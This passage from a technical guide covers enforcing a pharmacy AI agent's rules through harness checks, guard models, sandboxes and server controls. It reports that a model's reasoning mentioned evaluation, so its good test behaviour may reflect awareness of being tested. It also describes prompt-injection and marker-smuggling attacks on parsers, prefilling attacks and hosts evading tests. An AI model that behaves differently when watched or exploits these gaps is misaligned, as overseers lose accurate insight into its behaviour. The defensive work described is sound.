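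Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, weakens that assumption. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card reported a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in monitorability, which is how well an observer can use a model's reasoning to work out what it is doing. The card also reported that Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI made this comparison with far better access to the reasoning than its customers, who get only summaries.

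Transformer also notes that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so good behaviour in a test may partly reflect the model's awareness that it is being tested. For the same reason, a pharmacy that measures how often its guard catches planted problems could overestimate the guard's success with real customers.

Deployers can also receive alerts from OpenAI's monitoring of models such as Astra. *Misalignment monitoring* says the system covers the Responses API but not Chat Completions. It can stop a conversation only if the request uses certain features that let OpenAI recognise the next request as a continuation. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so a refund may go out before the alert arrives, and OpenAI notes that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions. The pharmacy should send these alerts to its staff queue but still check each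 refund before payment.

### Identifying the customer to the provider

The pharmacy's requests normally all reach the provider under the pharmacy's account. If one customer repeatedly asks for help with malware, the pharmacy appears to be breaking the provider's rules. OpenAI's `safety_identifier` field, which replaces the older `user` field for this purpose, lets the pharmacy label each request with a stable code for the customer who made it.

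User identifiers determine how many people lose access when OpenAI intervenes. In its rules on suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI says it may temporarily cut off an entire organisation that sends no identifiers. If the organisation sends an identifier for each user, OpenAI may cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings. These rules apply to organisations without a zero-data-retention arrangement. OpenAI's *Safety checks* also describes blocking an identifier completely when OpenAI has high confidence that the user broke its policies.

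A gateway can use such a code in the same way, for example to limit one customer's requests or count refusals per customer. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* describes a field for this in Vercel's gateway, with the same 64-character limit as OpenAI's field.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the username or email address. A hash function turns text into a fixed-length code that nobody can directly reverse, but a plain hash of an email address offers limited protection. Anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. The pharmacy can prevent this with a keyed hash:

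identifier = HMAC-SHA256(secret key, customer number).

The result is 64 characters long in hexadecimal. Only someone with the key can test a guess, so the key has to stay with the pharmacy. Using a separate key for each provider also stops two providers from matching their records by identifier.

Even a keyed hash reduces privacy, because it lets the provider link a customer's conversations over months. At a pharmacy, those conversations may reveal several illnesses. If one message contains the customer's name, the provider can connect the name to all the conversations. Changing the key every month would limit this, but it would also give a blocked customer a new identifier.

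A user identifier may not correspond to exactly one person, since one person can open several accounts and a family can share one. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests a session ID, which a visitor may be able to replace by starting a new session. The server should compute the identifier from the login, because a user who could set it in the browser could pose as someone else and get that person blocked.

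OpenAI's API also accepts up to 16 key-value pairs of `metadata`, with keys of up to 64 characters and values of up to 512. The pharmacy could record a case number and the version of its rules there, so that staff can find every response produced under a faulty rule. It should leave out customers' names and medicines, because staff can use the case number to look those up in the pharmacy's own records.

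### Showing text at once or checking it first

If the application shows streamed text to the customer immediately, a guard has no time to withhold it. The harness can instead collect some text, have the guard check it, and then release it.

Suppose the model starts writing after t seconds and produces r tokens per second. If the harness checks k tokens at a time and each check takes c seconds, the customer sees the first text after

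t + k/r + c seconds.

With t = 0.5, r = 80, k = 200 and c = 0.3, the first part of the reply appears after 0.5 + 200/80 + 0.3 = 3.3 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds without a check. The second and third parts of a 600-token reply appear after 5.8 and 8.3 seconds, because the model keeps generating text while the guard checks the previous part.

The next table compares several settings for this reply. It assumes that the guard rereads everything written so far at each check, to keep the context, and that every check takes 0.3 seconds. In practice, longer texts may take longer to check.

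| Tokens between checks | First text | Last text | Checks | Tokens the guard reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.5 s | 8.0 s | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.4 s | 8.3 s | 12 | 3,900 |
| 200 | 3.3 s | 8.3 s | 3 | 1,200 |
| 600 (whole reply) | 8.3 s | 8.3 s | 1 | 600 |

Checking delays the start of the reply much more than the end. Smaller pieces shorten the wait, but they increase the guard's work and make it more likely that a harmful statement will be split between pieces. For example, the first 200 tokens might explain the usual range of doses for adults, which the guard accepts. If the next piece begins "At your weight, use the top of that range", the guard can block that sentence, but the customer has already read the range. Holding each piece until the guard has also checked the next one would prevent this case, but would add another 2.5 seconds of delay.

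The pharmacy could stream answers about deliveries but hold the whole reply whenever the customer's question mentions a medicine. Holding the reply also prevents the customer from seeing partial text that the harness has to discard if the provider's classifier stops the response partway through.

OpenAI similarly distinguishes between users. As an early response to possible violations, it may delay the stream for one user while it runs more checks, and if a check fails, no text appears. The pharmacy's interface should therefore show that a reply is on its way, so that a delayed customer doesn't resend the refund request.

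## Enforcement when the model does not expose these features

The checks described so far depend on fields that some models and servers don't provide. If the pharmacy's harness finds no tool call in a response, either the model proposed no action or the call got lost on the way, and the response alone may not show which. Fields can be missing for four different reasons:

- The model's developer never trained it on a tool format or a system role, so it only takes in and produces ordinary text.
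- The model can produce tool calls, but the server or compatibility layer in front of it drops them or leaves the field empty.
- The provider runs the tools itself, so the deployer sees a call only after the tool has acted.
- The party that the policy should bind runs the model on its own machines and can remove any check there.

These cases need different remedies. A software update can repair a faulty server, for example, but it won't help if the operator doesn't want the check.

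### Models without a tool format or a system role

If the model has no tool-calling feature, a harness can create its own tool format. It describes `get_order` and `issue_refund` in the prompt, asks the model to write every reply as a JSON object in a fixed form, parses the reply, and checks the proposed call as usual. If there is no system role, the pharmacy's rules must go in the first user message. That message has the same role as the customer's text, so the harness should label it clearly and remove imitations of the label from customer messages.

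*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tests such a custom format in a prototype assistant for the control room of an electricity grid. The assistant answers operators' questions using measurements and a simulation of the Greek transmission network. Each model output must be a JSON object that either requests a tool or gives a final answer. At least one of the four models tested, gpt-oss, has a trained tool format, so the study shows that a harness can work without using that format, but not how well a model that lacks one would perform.

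A governance layer, which is ordinary code between the model and the tools, enforces four rules:

1. Only the nine tools on a fixed list can run.
2. A request can use at most five steps by default.
3. Three of the tools need the operator's approval. One simulates a line outage and two start forecasts.
4. Every number in the results that the operator sees must come from the tools or from the checked arguments of the calls.

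To enforce the approval rule, the layer issues a single-use token valid only for one user, session, tool and set of arguments. The operator confirms by clicking a prompt in the dashboard, so text in the chat can't count as approval. To enforce the rule on numbers, the layer gives each result an identifier such as F1. The model writes the identifier, and the layer replaces it with the value. If the model writes a number of its own, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary.

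The researchers ran 118 tasks three times on each of four self-hosted models, for a total of 1,416 runs. Fourteen of the tasks were adversarial, using attacks such as instructions hidden in tool results, false claims of authority and the reuse of an old approval token.

| Model | Runs with output that the layer could not parse | Tasks completed | Runs in which the rules held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.6% | 94.1% | 354 of 354 |
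| gpt-oss 20B | 2.5% | 89.8% | 354 of 354 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.1% | 92.4% | 354 of 354 |
| Command-R 35B | 1.7% | 91.0% | 354 of 354 |

An output that the layer can't parse leads to no action, so parse failures make the system less useful but don't break any rules. When the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, from 0 to 0.7, parse failures on Mistral-Nemo rose from 0.4% to 3.4%. The layer still enforced the rules in every run. It added 12 to 16 milliseconds to requests that took about two seconds.

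As with Leong's checks, the perfect record partly reflects the design, because the code is deterministic. But the layer did block actual model errors. In a separate set of 590 runs, it blocked all 15 of Mistral-Nemo's proposals to use tools outside the list. With argument checking turned off, 18 of 36 malformed requests reached the tools.

With the whole layer removed, the same model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it. In 36 of those runs, the operator had asked for the action in an ordinary request, and nothing else in the system could block it. The result therefore shows that the approvals came from the layer, but it is weak evidence of how often a model would ignore an instruction to wait for approval.

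Mylonas and colleagues assumed that nobody could tamper with the layer, and their gated tools only run simulations and forecasts. The rules also don't prevent mistakes that comply with them. In one run, the operator asked for the forecast of total load but received the forecast of generation, with every number genuine and correctly labelled.

The pharmacy could adapt the rule on numbers for dosing advice. The agent would refer to approved statements from the label by identifier, code would insert the text, and the harness would withhold any reply in which the agent wrote a figure or number word itself. That would stop "take 400 mg" and "take two", but not "at your weight, use the top of that range", which contains no number. Delivery dates and order totals would need identifiers too, because they contain numbers.

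### Recovering calls from text

Even when a model is trained on a tool format, software has to find the calls in its text. Leong used open-weight models on local servers, which did not always fill the `tool_calls` field. He therefore also counted a call when the text contained a JSON object that named the tool, or the tool's name followed by parentheses, but not when the text only mentioned the tool.

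That rule avoids one obvious error, but a parser based on it could still mistake a mention of a function for a call. If the pharmacy's agent wrote "I can't run `issue_refund()` without approval", the parser would treat the refusal as a call.

Special markers make the search more reliable. Output from Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has separate regions for reasoning, answer and tool calls, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). vLLM is open-source software for serving models. Its parser looks for the markers that open and close each region, each call and each argument. The code that vLLM publishes shows what happens when the output is irregular:

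| What the model writes | What the parser returns |
|---|---|
| A call without a tool name | No call |
| A call that breaks off before its closing marker | No call |
| `140 dollars` where the format announces a number | The text "140 dollars" |
| A text argument that contains a closing marker | A value that ends at that marker |

The harness has to check the types again after parsing because of the third row. vLLM documents the limitation in the last row. The parser works on decoded text, where a marker the model copied from a customer's message looks the same as a real one.

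Suppose a customer's complaint includes the text of the markers, followed by an `amount` argument, and the model copies the complaint into the `reason` argument of a refund. The parser would end the reason early and could read the customer's text as the real amount. The refund limit would still hold if the harness checks the parsed amount and passes that value to the payment service, but the customer could receive $90 when the model had proposed $40. The harness can prevent this by removing marker text from customers' messages before the model reads them.

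An invented refund costs the pharmacy money, while a missed one only delays the customer. The parser should therefore accept a refund call only if the whole output fits the expected form, and it shouldn't repair a damaged amount by guessing.

Software can still report that a call seems to have failed. In the Groq forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a representative of Groq, which hosts the model, says the company made its parser more aggressive in detecting failed attempts at a call. When the parser detects one, the API returns an HTTP 400 error, and the customer's software can resend the request. Retrying is safer than repairing the call because the model has to produce a complete one before anything runs.

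### Servers that lose the fields

A server can lose most of a capable model's tool calls. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran Moonshot's own test, with about 4,000 requests, on an earlier model, Kimi K2. The test produced 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's API but only 218 when vLLM served the same model.

The engineer found three causes:

1. vLLM left out a setting that adds the assistant's header to the end of the prompt. Without the header, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply. vLLM had dropped the setting as a security precaution, because the template's code did not list it by name.
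2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
3. The parser expected identifiers such as `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser failed and discarded the call. According to Moonshot, the model can pick up the shorter form from earlier calls in the conversation. Moonshot's own API renames those before the model reads them.

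After repairs, the count rose to 1,007 valid calls according to the post's results table, or 971 according to its text. More than 300 attempted calls still failed validation. In some of them, the model called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but not in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents this with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not yet support for the model. The newer Kimi K3 parser does. By default, vLLM constrains generation when a request forces a tool call or a tool has strict mode on.

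This kind of fault can mislead someone who monitors an agent. Before the repairs, 3,705 of the responses ended with `stop`, the code for a normal answer, compared with 2,679 on Moonshot's API. A dashboard that counted tool calls would have shown few of them, which would have made the agent look cautious.

A gateway can also report success when it has failed. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* reports that on the day the company launched Kimi K2.5, an overloaded gateway returned empty responses with HTTP status 200, the code for success. With the correct code, 429, customers' software would have known to try again. If the pharmacy's guard model were behind such a gateway, the harness might treat an empty verdict as no objection, so it should release a reply only after an explicit "allowed".

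Deployers can test for these faults by sending the same prompts to the host and to the original developer's API. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* automates this for Kimi K2 by comparing finish reasons and tool calls. A small test is enough for the pharmacy, which could keep 50 conversations that should end in a call to `issue_refund`, run them after every update, and investigate if the number of calls falls.

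If the pharmacy can't repair the server, it can go back to using its own JSON format in ordinary text. The payment service should still check every refund, so that a server fault can stop a proposal from arriving but can't cause an unapproved refund to be paid.

### Guard models and base rates

The dosing rule applies to free text, which software has to interpret. Keyword searches do this badly. Leong first used a keyword search to test whether GPT-4.1-mini recognised a forged claim of authority, and got a detection rate of 98.7%. Two judges who reviewed responses blind found that the model had called the claim fabricated in at most 1 of 150. The search had mostly matched negated phrases. A pharmacy that searched for "recommend" and "dose" would likewise flag "I can't recommend a dose".

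A guard model can take the meaning of the sentence into account, but most of its alarms may still be false. Let π be the share of replies that break the rule, s the share of violations that the guard catches, and f the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is correct, called the precision, is

precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose the guard catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable replies, and 1% of replies contain dosing advice. Out of 10,000 replies:

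| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing advice | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 387 alarms, or about 23%, are correct. The guard rarely flags acceptable replies, but they are 99 times as common as unacceptable ones.

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, got almost the same figure from test results. Ge had language models judge whether a tool call was consistent with the user's task. On a set of Chinese examples, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.0% of malicious calls and wrongly blocked 3.2% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 22.7% if 1% of calls are attacks. One passage of the paper attributes this precision to the best local judge, but the results table shows it is for GPT-4o-mini, a cloud model. The best local model, Qwen2.5-14B, reached 9.3%.

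The two figures agree because the error rates are similar. Ge's judges assessed tool calls, which are easier to define than dosing advice. The result also depends heavily on the test set. On a machine-translated English version, GPT-4o-mini wrongly blocked 12.3% of harmless calls, which lowers the precision to 7.3%. These models are old, but most of a newer guard's blocks can also be wrong. Shang and colleagues' trained guard caught 91.8% of violating episodes and blocked 7.5% of compliant ones. If 1% of episodes were violations, about 11% of its blocks would be correct.

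Fewer false alarms improve precision much more than a higher catch rate does. If the guard in the example caught 99% of violations instead of 90%, its precision would rise from 23% to 25%. Halving its false alarm rate to 1.5% would raise its precision to 38%. Ge tried to reduce false alarms by having a second model review every call that the first one blocked. The pair caught 91.9% of the malicious Chinese examples and wrongly blocked 1.9% of the harmless ones, for a precision of 32.8%. But the median check took 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for GPT-4o-mini alone.

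The pharmacy can also raise the base rate of violations by checking only replies to questions about medicines. Suppose these make up 1,000 of the 10,000 replies and include all 100 violations. With the same error rates, the guard would raise 117 alarms, and 77% of them would be correct. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the guard is most likely to wrongly flag acceptable replies when they are about medicines. If it flagged 10% of them, half its alarms would be correct.

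Whether 23% precision is acceptable depends on what the harness does after an alarm. Blocking every flagged reply would keep dosing advice from 90 customers but would also deny 297 customers an acceptable answer. If a pharmacist instead spent one minute reviewing each flagged reply, the review would take about six and a half hours per 10,000 replies. Ge also recommends human review or automatic reversal of the action over silent blocking.

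The catch rate may be lower when someone tries to deceive the guard. Ge wrote 30 examples meant to do this, such as calls with false claims of authority, and GPT-4o-mini caught half. GPT-4o-mini had also generated the main test set, so the higher figures on that set may not carry over to attacks that people write.

### Limiting effects whatever the model writes

Sandboxes, credentials and network rules work without parsing the model's output. If the agent's machine has no payment credentials and only limited network access, the model can move money only through the payment service, which receives an order number and an amount however the model expressed its request. A rule about money can therefore remain strict even when the model has no tool format.

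Limits on the resource itself also cover actions that a checker's pattern would miss. In one of Leong's experiments, with 14,294 trials, models had a tool that could delete folders. The average violation rate was 1.21% when he counted only calls whose argument contained the protected folder's path, and 12.9% when he also counted calls that deleted a folder containing the protected one. He chose the wider count after seeing the data, so neither figure is a firm estimate. But deleting the containing folder also deletes the protected one, so a file permission that forbids deleting the protected folder would stop both kinds of call.

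These limits only help if the deployer turns them on. Ge examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, as it stood in March 2026. It could run the agent in an isolated container, but this was off by default. Its limits on the agent's behaviour were in a text file that the framework inserted into the prompt, so they worked only if the model followed them.

Isolation adds little delay. In Ge's measurements, starting a sandbox took about one millisecond. In a test of the complete system on 100 calls, the parts other than the language model added about 18 milliseconds. The language model did all the blocking in that test, so the test measured the sandbox's overhead, not how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

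The main weakness of these methods is that they are coarse. For example, a payment processor may let a credential issue either any refund or none. The pharmacy then needs a small server of its own that holds the credential, adds up the refunds for each order and requires approval when the total exceeds $100.

None of these methods can enforce the dosing rule, because the advice does harm when the customer reads it, and the agent's job is to show text to the customer.

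### Tools that the provider runs

Parsing doesn't help with provider-run tools, because even a well-formed record of a call may arrive after the tool has acted. The pharmacy has to enforce its policy before it sends the request, or at a system the tool needs to reach.

The surest measure is to leave the tool out of the request. If the pharmacy needs web search, it can offer a search tool that runs in its own harness, where it can check each query. The pharmacy then has to operate the tool and handle an extra exchange with the model for each search.

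If the pharmacy keeps the provider's version, it can limit the information it sends to the model. When a customer asks whether two medicines are safe together, the model might include the customer's name in a search. To prevent this, the harness can replace the name with a code such as C-204 before it sends the conversation. Automatic removal can miss a name, however, and a rare combination of medicines and a small town may identify someone even without a name. The harness also can't remove the names of the medicines, because the model needs them to answer the question.

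Some hosted agents can use a stored credential to act on outside services. If the pharmacy connected such an agent to its payments, refund calls would not pass through the harness, but the pharmacy could direct the connection to its own refund server. That server would check the running total, queue any refund over $100, and return "waiting for approval" to the agent.

To enforce the record rule, the pharmacy could give each conversation a short-lived credential that gives access only to the logged-in customer's orders. If the hosted agent can't use a separate credential for each customer, the harness should look up the customer's orders itself and put only those in the request.

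The provider's logs can still show afterward that a search contained personal data, so the pharmacy can fix its redaction and inform the customer. The final reply also still reaches the harness before the customer, so a guard can check it for dosing advice even when the provider ran every tool.

### Open weights and a willing host

A deployer that runs an open-weight model itself can enforce more than a customer of a closed API. The article that O'Reilly republished lists controls that such a deployer has and that closed APIs restrict or withhold. The deployer can read the model's complete reasoning and the probability of every possible next token. It can constrain output to any format it can define, whereas most APIs support only JSON. It can also prefill the model's reply, which means writing the beginning of it. Anthropic's API allowed prefilling until the launch of the Claude 4.6 models.

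To enforce the dosing rule, the pharmacy could prefill every answer about a medicine with "I can't advise on your own dose. The label says". The model would continue from there, which makes a general answer more likely. Prefilling doesn't control what the model writes next, so a guard would still have to check the rest.

The pharmacy could go further and restrict these answers to sentences a pharmacist has approved, so that the model chooses a sentence instead of writing one. That would provide hard enforcement for part of the dosing rule, as long as the harness recognised every question about a medicine. The agent might still pick an approved sentence that misleads a particular customer, and it could no longer answer questions the pharmacist hadn't foreseen.

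A host also controls the prompt template. vLLM describes a program for Kimi K3 that builds the sequence of tokens directly, instead of first writing the whole request as text. This preserves the boundaries of the control tokens, so the program can prevent a marker typed by a customer from becoming a real control token. The host can also edit the model's cached values to give the pharmacy's instructions more weight, as in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues.

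In exchange, the pharmacy would have to find faults like those in the Kimi K2 server, and it would lose the classifiers and marked refusals that a provider such as Anthropic supplies. If it rented an open-weight model from a hosting company, it would have only the controls that the company exposed.

### Open weights and an unwilling host

The same controls let a host remove a policy. Someone who runs the model can delete the system prompt, turn off the guard, retrain the model, or prefill the start of a compliant answer to a forbidden request. The article republished by O'Reilly mentions a study in which prefilling attacks worked very well even against leading open-weight models.

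The model's developer can do little about this after release, even when hosts want the model to work well. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that wrong settings had caused many of the poor results users reported. On its own API, the company could force the correct values, such as a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. For other hosts, it published a set of tests, gave them early access to models, worked on fixes to the open-source serving software and promised a public leaderboard. It concluded that the more widely others deploy the weights, "the less controllable the quality becomes".

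Those measures work because a host gains customers by doing well on the tests. A host that wanted to evade a usage policy could run the approved set-up when it expected a test and a different one the rest of the time. Before release, the developer can make evasion harder by training the model to refuse some requests. It can also take legal action if the licence forbids the use, but neither option gives it an enforcement point in the host's system.

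The pharmacy could face this problem if it belonged to a chain. Suppose head office writes the three rules, but each branch runs an open-weight agent on its own computers. A branch that wants to please customers might raise its refund limit or let the agent give dosing advice. Head office can't rely on the branch's harness checks or logs, because the branch can change both.

Head office can still enforce rules at the systems it runs. If every refund goes through its payment service, the branch's agent can't pay out $140 without approval from head office staff. If the order records stay on a central server that verifies customers' logins itself, the branch can't get the records of customers who haven't logged in, though it can still copy the records it legitimately receives. For dosing advice, head office can rely only on contracts, complaints and test purchases, because the text goes from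 the branch's computer to the customer without passing through any system head office controls.

The table applies the substitutes to the pharmacy's rules. In the last row, head office sets the rules and a branch runs the model.

| Case | Refunds over $100 need approval | Order records only for the customer who ordered | No individual dosing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trained tool format or system role | Hard: the harness accepts only a complete JSON call, and the payment service checks the total | Hard: the order server takes the customer's identity from the login | Soft: rules in the first message and a guard on the reply |
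| Server drops or fails to fill the fields | Hard at the payment service, though lost calls delay refunds | Hard at the order server | Soft: a guard on the reply, with an empty verdict treated as a failed check |
| Provider-run tools | Hard only if refunds go through the pharmacy's own server | Hard for access with a credential for each customer; data already sent can't be recalled | Soft: a guard on the final reply before the customer sees it |
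| Open-weight model run by a branch | Hard only if head office controls the payments | Hard only for records still on head office's server | No technical enforcement: contracts and test purchases |
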